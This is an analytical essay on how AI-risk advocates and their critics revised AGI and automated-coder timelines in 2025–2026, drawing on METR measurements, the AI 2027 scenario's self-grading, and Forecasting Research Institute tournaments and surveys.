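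The *AI 2027* team also published a forecast with much longer timelines than its own. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected, according to a copy of its six-month review on Longterm Wiki. Tripling the wait in Lifland's model would put their arrival in the early to mid-2030s. In the review, FutureSearch set its forecast beside remarks by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had said in October 2025 that the bottleneck for coding agents was "Actually making it work". The *AI 2027* team wouldn't have invited FutureSearch to take part if it had wanted to hide disagreement, although few of the scenario's readers will have opened a technical appendix.

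The team's replacement model came out about a month after Claude Opus 4.5. In January, when programmers were already handing Opus 4.5 whole projects, Kokotajlo gave December 2030 as his median forecast, later than any he had given since 2020. If he had been quicker to accept signs of AI progress than signs of a slowdown, he should have been shortening his forecast by then.

### Greenblatt's odds

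Greenblatt's forecasts are easier to analyse than the medians because he gave probabilities for the same date each time. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Two weeks after GPT-5 came out, he put it at about 15%. His odds fell from 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 to 0.15/0.85 = 0.18. He therefore treated the year's evidence as about half as likely in a world where full automation was coming by the end of 2028 as in one where it wasn't (0.18/0.33 = 0.53).

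He had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was two hours and seventeen minutes, nearly two doublings short. He also thought pretraining was giving weaker returns than it used to. But he didn't think scaling had stopped, and he saw the year's steady progress as evidence that fairly fast progress would last longer. His estimate for the start of 2033 therefore fell only from 50% to 45%, which multiplies the odds by 0.82.

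One reader suggested that the safety researcher had lengthened his timelines too readily in response to a single model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap rather than impressive.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reversed course and raised his probability for the end of 2028 to "a bit below 30%". If we round that up to 30%, his odds rose from 0.18 to 0.43, a factor of 2.4, so he seems to have reacted more strongly to good news about AI than to bad.

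Most of that difference arises because the 30% is for a slightly easier milestone. AI reaches it when a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave "perhaps 26%" for full automation, which is closer to what he had forecast before. Using 26%, the odds are 0.35 and the factor is about 2.0. So he roughly halved his odds after the disappointments of 2025, doubled them after the surprises of early 2026, and ended up one percentage point from where he began.

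The evidence in 2026 was probably stronger too. GPT-5 had fallen short of an optimistic scenario, whereas Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and then Opus 4.6 each beat his actual expectations. In his own tests, AI had also completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large programming projects with easily checked results. Someone biased towards alarm could have used this evidence to justify more than a doubling.

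Greenblatt also included evidence on the other side. AI still had poor judgement, which was improving more slowly than its other abilities, and it did "a lot of stupid stuff" when he tried to automate research projects. He calls his numbers unstable and says he moved towards longer timelines in the week before publishing, just from thinking about them more. His estimates are so rough that the near-perfect symmetry of his two updates is partly luck.

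### Shorter forecasts in 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also expected slower progress than she saw. On January 14 she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, up from about five. On March 5 she wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative, because METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about twelve hours. If that noisy estimate was right, more than half of the doublings she had expected for the year had come in the first two months.

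In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used METR's data to cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also made a change that relied more on judgement. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he reduced this to one-year tasks because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

Dividing the required horizon by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the easier requirement could account for more than a third of the shift. A forecaster could easily shorten a timeline unnoticed by changing a number like this, because nobody knows the right value. But Lifland's median moved about as far, apparently without that change.

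The August update was smaller. The team added methods that didn't depend on time horizons, and Kokotajlo's favourite used "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. He thought AI had doubled their speed, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That simple calculation gives May 2028. The full model also includes feedback effects, and his overall median was November 2027.

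The estimate of how quickly uplift was growing relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Many of them own shares in the company and may like to think its products are powerful. Lifland and colleagues assumed that the employees exaggerate, but noted that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration was getting worse. For example, if employees always reported double the real gain (uplift minus 1), the reported gain would have risen from 0.25 to 3 and the real gain from 0.125 to 1.5, both twelvefold increases.

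Data from people who profit from AI can therefore carry their optimism into a safety advocate's forecast, even if the nonprofit's forecasters are honest.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him similar dates, and became somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three. The team said they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views and had tried not to look at the results while choosing numbers. Lifland admitted that he had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his numbers.

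The largest shortening of timelines came on November 10, five days after METR published its investigation of Anthropic. METR's main estimate, as described in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, was that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

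Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on METR's guess, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of reaching 1.7 by then was less than 4%. Either the model or the measurement may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed their model. All of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

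Critics can make their best case with this episode. The team reached its conclusion within days, admitted that its hurried modelling might contain errors, and called for a pause or slowdown in the same post. Outsiders also can't check all the evidence. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training couldn't explain the speed-up, but the public report didn't include the supporting evidence.

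Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the measurement deserved more doubt. He endorsed METR's findings in his own explainer but later became less comfortable with them. METR hadn't ruled out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for *experiments*. According to a model by Greenblatt, if that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast even if AI had become no more helpful.

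Tadepalli also distrusts Anthropic employees' self-reports. In informal polls, they said AI made their work up to twelve times faster. He calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models, the median answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

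Other people who worry about AI risk were more cautious than the AI Futures team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. But he also thought many of them should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic described how fast they were moving, and that METR's report only made them catch up.

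In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that he had become much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. After reading the report, he believed that a shortage of computing power for experiments wasn't holding progress back yet, but he thought it could do so later. Someone who simply wanted to raise the alarm would have had little reason to distinguish between the two predictions.

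### Other advocates, including some who didn't move

For an article in MIT Technology Review in December 2025, Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Broadly, they thought recent developments had made AGI look somewhat further away, and felt some relief. They remained as committed to their cause and wanted stronger regulation.

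Advocates who move their AGI forecast from 2028 to 2031 may have little reason to change their policies, because they haven't learned much about whether AGI will be safe and three extra years isn't long for a government to prepare. A critic might argue that if a slowdown can't change their policies, those policies never depended on evidence. The interviews would support that criticism more strongly if the advocates had moved AGI to 2060 and still wanted emergency laws.

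Rob Wiblin described a wider swing in forecasts on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said OpenAI's first reasoning models persuaded many people early in 2025 that AGI was near, but in the second half of the year forecasts moved later than they had been before those models appeared. 80,000 Hours benefits if its audience thinks AI risk is urgent, but its host told that audience that people now expected AGI later.

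Some people barely changed their forecasts. A commenter in one online discussion had expected AGI between 2024 and 2027, and reported adjusting only the early end of that range, since those years had passed. This may have been reasonable, because people who begin very confident can apply the rules of probability correctly and barely change their minds. For example, someone might spread 90% evenly over those four years and leave 10% for later. After two years without AGI, 45 points remain before 2028 and 10 from 2028 on, so the chance of AGI before 2028 falls only from 90% to 82%. Another participant in the same discussion, with a median in the mid-2030s, hadn't changed much either.

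Anthropic, the organisation that most needed investors to believe in fast progress, kept its early forecast in 2025. It told the American government in March that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and in September, a month after GPT-5, its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that this was still roughly its view. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argued that it was unlikely to come true and that a later date was more likely. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra commented on his draft.

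### Whether they were slower to lengthen than to shorten

If money or influence biased these forecasters towards alarm, they should have been slower to accept signs of a plateau than signs of acceleration. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later by about three and a half months for each month that passed. From then until August 2026, his Automated Coder median moved earlier by a little over three months per month. Lifland's corresponding medians moved later by nearly five months per month, starting in April 2025, and then earlier by a little over three. These figures show no sign that either forecaster was reluctant to lengthen his timelines.

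However, this comparison doesn't account for how a forecast can drift without any news. If someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given month, provided it hasn't arrived already, her median moves a month later every month. After subtracting that drift, Kokotajlo lengthened his forecast by about two and a half months per month and shortened it by more than four, while Lifland's two rates are much closer together. Neither man's forecast spreads the risk that evenly, so the right correction is probably smaller. The November update would also make the shortening look faster.

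The delays before they published revisions don't fit the accusation well either. Greenblatt lengthened his timelines 13 days after GPT-5, and Kokotajlo did so in the same month. After Opus 4.5, AI Futures Project took more than four months to publish shorter forecasts, and published longer ones in the meantime. It then took only five days after METR's report. They seem to have revised faster when a single event prompted them than when evidence built up gradually, whether it favored longer or shorter timelines.

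A forecaster who fully uses the evidence each time should find it hard to predict the direction of the next revision. Not counting small adjustments, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022 and then later three times, and the three main updates of 2026 all moved his forecasts earlier. His revisions therefore changed direction twice, and ten coin tosses would switch between heads and tails two or fewer times only about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence, and the forecasts don't all concern the same milestone, but it suggests that he tends to move too little at each step, in both directions, and then has to move again.

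His record also counts against the suggestion that advocates protect their budgets by keeping the predicted danger a few years away. Between December 2022 and January 2025 his median stayed at 2027, though someone with that motive should have started moving the date back as it approached. In February 2024 he also wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because that was about when AGI would become 50% likely, and people who privately expect a plateau don't usually make that sort of plan.

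It is unclear which news these forecasters would welcome. When Kokotajlo shared the November update, he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger. Shorter timelines may help his charity raise money, but he also thinks they make it more likely that he and everyone he knows will die. Any wishful thinking could therefore have pushed his forecast toward longer timelines, against his financial interest.

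Lifland has been unusually candid about how other people have influenced his timelines. In 2021 his median was around 2060, and he discounted the views of people in the field because he generally assumed it attracted those who already had short timelines. By mid-2024 his median had moved from 2038 to 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

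This is what critics mean by groupthink, and Lifland's earlier caution makes it more striking. But his friends may also have given him good arguments. He attributes only three of the 29 years by which his median fell between 2021 and April 2025 to the people around him, though other people's views probably had some part in the rest. He moved from 2060 to 2050 after AI did much better than he had expected on two benchmarks, and then to 2038 probably because of progress such as GPT-4, along with his reflections on a forecast revision by Cotra.

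Kokotajlo also moved his forecasts later partly because of his peers. Greenblatt helped persuade him to lengthen his timelines in August 2025, and a year later he used a slower growth rate for coding uplift, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland. Even so, the gap between Kokotajlo's AGI median and Lifland's later one grew from about three years in April 2025 to about four years the following January. When a reader remarked in August 2026 that the team's forecasts weren't getting any closer, a member of the team said this was causing them increasing angst.

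Kokotajlo's changes of employer offer a small test of whether a workplace shapes a forecast. In 2022, the year he joined OpenAI, where colleagues and share options both encouraged optimism about progress, his median forecast moved from 2029 to 2027. It didn't move back when he left in 2024. It moved later by about two and a half years while he was running a nonprofit that had become famous for a scenario set in 2027. The first change fits the idea that people adopt their employer's outlook, but the last one contradicts it.

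This evidence comes from a handful of people who read one another's drafts and borrow one another's estimates, so three of them lengthening their timelines is much weaker evidence than three independent forecasters doing the same. They may also be unrepresentative, because someone who publishes a dated forecast and then a table of every revision is probably more willing than most to admit being wrong. Advocates who never give a date can fail to update without anyone noticing. A fairer test would ask staff at many safety organisations, including people who have never published a forecast, to privately estimate the probability of the same milestone every three months.

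## Whether critics updated, and which side has forecast better

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts are easy to check because they published dates and then revised them. Most of their critics never gave a date, but we can still compare what critics said in the second half of 2025, when the news seemed to favour them, with what they said after coding agents improved that winter. Critics have changed their forecast if they now give a different date or probability for the same event, but not if they have only shifted their emphasis to another topic.

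### Sacks and Krishnan

David Sacks came closest to a forecast on his podcast. All-In Predictions (2025), an unofficial website that tracks the hosts' predictions, quotes him saying "we're not in like a loop of recursive self-improvement" and that the leading companies weren't suddenly going to achieve AGI. The website lists this as a prediction through at least 2028, but he gives no year in the quote, so it would be unfair to score him on that date.

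Sacks's August 2025 description of the race, with companies repeatedly overtaking one another, is easier to check. *AI 2027* put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it estimated that the real lead was zero to two months. Sacks was right on this point, and the safety advocates' forecast was wrong.

Sacks's remark about self-improvement has held up less well. In November 2026 METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which looks like the start of a self-improvement loop. Sacks was describing 2025 and may have been right at the time, but an official who planned around his remark would have had to reconsider within about a year.

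By January 2026, programmers were handing whole projects to AI. In Bove's account of Davos that month, Sacks neither repeated nor withdrew his doubts about a take-off. He worried about "1,200 different AI laws in the states" and criticised Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. He argued that too many laws could lose America the AI race. That argument doesn't depend on slow progress, so he could make it without defending his doubts.

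Sriram Krishnan seems to have changed his mind more. In August 2025 he thought GPT-5 had effectively disproved the idea that AGI was imminent, and by July 2026 he was talking about riding an exponential. But someone can expect rapid growth and still think AGI is fifteen years away. Neither remark includes a year, so the only way to find out whether his timeline changed is to ask him for a probability, such as the chance that AI can do most office work by 2030, and ask again after the next big release.

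Undated claims of a plateau have the same problem. In *AI #157*, from February 2026, just after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Zvi Mowshowitz mocked people who had said two weeks earlier that progress was following a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens. He admitted that they might be right next time, since the early part of a sigmoid looks like exponential growth, and called this "perfect cope".

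### Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor

In August 2025 Gary Marcus suggested that AGI was perhaps eight to fifteen years away, or 2033 to 2040, so nobody can score that forecast yet. A narrower claim he made about mathematics has already failed. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's recent success in the field, and Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

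When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, Marcus (2026) accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it looked like a genuine advance. He also found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating", as he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. The organisation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests had just reported that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on each puzzle, recording where the parts were and what each control did.

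Whether this vindicates Marcus depends on how Astra came to write those notes. He was right that ordinary language models lacked something important if OpenAI built in a special symbolic component. But if Astra learned to write the notes through more pretraining and reinforcement learning, scaling supplied what he thought was missing. Marcus complains that OpenAI hasn't explained how the system works, so he had little basis for choosing the interpretation that suited him.

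Still, his remaining doubts were reasonable. He suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer and would have many problems with open-ended work. Two months later, Epoch AI found much the same when it ran tests on its own staff's tasks.

Marcus began to put more emphasis on danger. He doubted that the world was ready for Astra, and within a week he passed on the concerns of the mathematician Terence Tao and of Jacob Coxon in *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026), though he rejected Coxon's fear of extinction by 2030. He wanted regulation both when he thought progress was disappointing and when he was impressed, which fits badly with the idea that people doubt AI's abilities in order to avoid regulation.

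Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology even when the technology itself improves quickly. A sudden improvement in coding agents doesn't contradict their argument.

The early evidence on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mixed. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most forecasters expected. But people are adopting it faster than forecasters expected. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual sales of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Both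 results are consistent with a timescale of "decades". For critics to be able to score the claim, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to name a share of work that AI will not be doing by, say, 2030.

### Karpathy's two months

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works independently, changed his view publicly and unusually quickly. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said nobody could yet use an AI agent as an employee "because they just don't work". He said agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. Patel asked why fixing this would take ten years instead of one or fifty. Karpathy said about 15 years of watching other people's predictions had given him an intuition that the problems were solvable but hard, and "it just feels like a decade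 to me".

The interview caused a stir. One executive wrote that if it didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would, according to Fortune (2025).

Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% of it in December. Business Today's *Never felt this behind* (2025) quotes him as saying he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In a March interview, he said he hadn't written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*).

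The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) overstates this a little by describing it as a dramatic reversal by someone who had called agents useless. In the October interview, Karpathy also called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day. Willison (2025) pointed out at the time that Karpathy was using a strict definition, under which an agent has to be something like an employee or an intern.

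The agents of January 2026 still couldn't replace an employee. Karpathy complained that they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, didn't ask for clarification, and wrote a thousand lines of code where a hundred would do. He advised people with important code to "watch them like a hawk". He had completely changed his mind about whether agents could write most of his code, but in these remarks he didn't revise his estimate that an agent able to replace an employee was a decade away.

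His update is convincing because he changed how he worked as well as what he said. He admitted that the change hurt his ego, and it made a famous interview look dated within weeks. He also updated faster than the AI Futures Project, which published shorter timelines more than four months after Claude Opus 4.5 was released. A programmer who uses agents every day gets evidence sooner than a forecaster who waits for METR's next measurement, so the difference in speed may have little to do with bias.

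### How *AI 2027* graded itself

Safety advocates have a forecast, AI 2027, detailed enough to be proved wrong. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. For each numerical prediction, the team estimated how fast actual progress had been relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule and 50% meaning half as fast. It then grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups, which gave about 65%.

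The team published the scenario in April 2025, 21 months before its take-off was due to begin in January 2027. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027 and the end from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so its adjusted dates were later than these, by about half a year for the start and a year for the end.

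One of the scenario's worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

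The team reported that METR's time horizon at 80% success had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates. It also reported that the horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph it showed readers in 2025, which contained an error. The second figure is the right one for scoring the published forecast.

The team also reported that the fifteen predictions, taken individually, had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. It preferred a figure lower than both because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule and which the team thought less important. A team trying to flatter itself, or to make the danger look closer, would have chosen one of the higher figures.

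In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note saying that progress now looked more like 75% of the predicted pace, and in August the team put it at between 70% and 90%. The August estimate isn't quite comparable with the earlier ones, because it excluded expired predictions. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. They also included old predictions about computing power, which had been among the more accurate ones, so the net effect is hard to guess.

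The team said its biggest error was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI, because the survey it had chosen showed no change. It had also expected China to start merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but it hadn't heard of this happening and thought it would have.

The most obvious weakness is that the people who made the predictions also graded them. This matters most for "uplift", how much AI speeds up a company's research, because no benchmark measures it. The team had assumed too much uplift at the start of 2025, before METR found that AI was slowing experienced programmers down. Its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original assumption for the start, so the grade showed hardly any progress, although the team believed there had been a good deal. In a comment, a member of the AI Futures Project called the result arguably "unfairly harsh". A team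 that grades itself by judgment could just as easily be too generous.

Vague predictions are also hard to check. One reader objected that the team had estimated the leading company's lead without naming the company. As another check, several outsiders, including some sceptics, could grade the predictions separately and publish how much they disagreed.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by someone other than Leopold Aschenbrenner, grades major predictions from his June 2024 essay. It rates three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

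### Most forecasters were too slow

*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but nearly everyone else predicted slower progress. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks readers could have corrected for this by assuming that anything promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

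The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the best model had reached 94% by September.

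Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he has long argued that people should take short timelines seriously. The result also depends on the period examined. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that roughly tracks the *AI 2027* view of the world. Its respondents expected a score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. Someone who looked only at that benchmark in late 2025 would have concluded that the optimists had overestimated progress, yet the same respondents underestimated AI companies' total revenue by about half. The mathematics results, however, are so far outside most forecasts that choosing different dates wouldn't prove right the people who expected slow progress.

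### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make and score predictions, has the best evidence on whether people who worry about AI forecast better. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, about half of them experts and half superforecasters, answered questions about threats to humanity. They debated the questions over several months, and the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that helped others.

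By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
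| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. All four results depended on language models improving very quickly after 2022, so anyone who missed that would probably miss all four. Treating them as one test gives odds of roughly 3 to 1 in favour of the experts. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the four results are independent.

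Experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters because they tend to expect any new technology to arrive quickly, not because they understood AI better. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Experts predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

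Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate forecasters were and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

That finding is limited because the accuracy scores include questions about bioweapons and carbon capture. People who were good at predicting AI in particular might still have been more worried about it, and four AI questions are too few to tell. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

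### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of the survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11.

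When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR announced that a preview of Claude Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings. The experts allowed a little over eight months for this, which implies one doubling every seven months. That was the rate before mid-2024, but by April 2026 the horizon had been growing faster for nearly two years. Many panellists may have hedged between the old trend and the new one, as Todd says he did in 2025. Financial motives don't seem necessary to explain their forecasts, since superforecasters have no obvious reason to want AI progress to look slow.

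On average, panellists had raised their forecasts slightly. The institute asked about AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rate a 7 and electricity an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in mid-2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average for superforecasters, who had been the most wrong about AI, rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Across the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much, during months when AI was beating most predictions.

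The panel's headline date for AGI, 2050, is also easy to misread because it is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 50% chance that, *if* this happens, it will be by 2050. That makes AGI only 40% likely by 2050, so the date by which it is 50% likely must be later, and the experts' other answers imply roughly 2057. Superforecasters had a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

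These questions ask what the panel will think in the future, which can differ from what will be true. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its report of an earlier question because the report had confused the two. The comments also say that titotal, who had criticised *AI 2027*'s model, published an explanation of the mistake.

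LEAP gives little evidence that expecting faster progress makes people more afraid. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028 and experts by 2030, yet 70% of superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts. The public's median forecast was the latest, at 2037, and only 42% of the public thought AI would be good for the country.

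### Why accuracy about capability doesn't settle the risk

A forecast of AI catastrophe combines at least two judgements: how likely AI is to become powerful enough, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Someone who puts these at 90% and 1% estimates the total risk at 0.9%, while someone who puts both at 30% estimates it at 9%. If very powerful AI arrives, the first person will have forecast capability better, but we still wouldn't know which of them was right about the danger. Marc Andreessen's position in 2023 was much like the first person's.

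*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find evidence that would bring the two sides together. In the spring of 2023, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The "concerned" participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most.

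The participants remained far apart. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article that Ethical Psychology reposted, concluded that a lack of information couldn't explain the disagreement, because the participants had been exposed to a huge amount of information and contrary opinion without dramatically changing their beliefs.

A few surprises wouldn't be enough to bring the two groups together. Suppose both see a piece of evidence and agree that it is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptics should raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to about 0.36%, and the concerned group should raise theirs from 20% to 43%. Both groups have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 43. To bring the sceptics up to the concerned group's original 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if AI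 will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

The project didn't test which group was more accurate, and could hardly have done so with 22 people. The sceptics' colleagues in the 2022 tournament had badly underestimated AI. That is a reason for the sceptics to be less sure that powerful AI is far off, but a much weaker reason to change their view of how such an AI would behave.

In November 2026 Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects full automation around 2040. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises their forecasts: Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Neither thought this a huge difference, and they agreed that society needs a plan. They also disagreed about how well vastly more numerous and capable AIs would treat people,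 and how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice, which even a perfect forecast of the date wouldn't settle.

Predicting one capability may not help much in predicting the next, either. Tadepalli makes this point about METR's November report, which concerns how fast AI can automate AI research. People with longer timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research but expect it to have trouble collecting the data it would need to become superhuman in other fields, so faster research at Anthropic doesn't show that they are wrong.

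Forecasters can build a track record on smaller disasters but not on extinction, since nobody would be left to score a correct prediction. In LEAP's ninth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, smaller harms from AI, and losses from cybercrime. Someone who predicts the smaller harms and cybercrime losses well for several years would deserve more trust about AI's dangers than someone who only predicts benchmark scores, although a loss of control over AI could have quite different causes from online theft.
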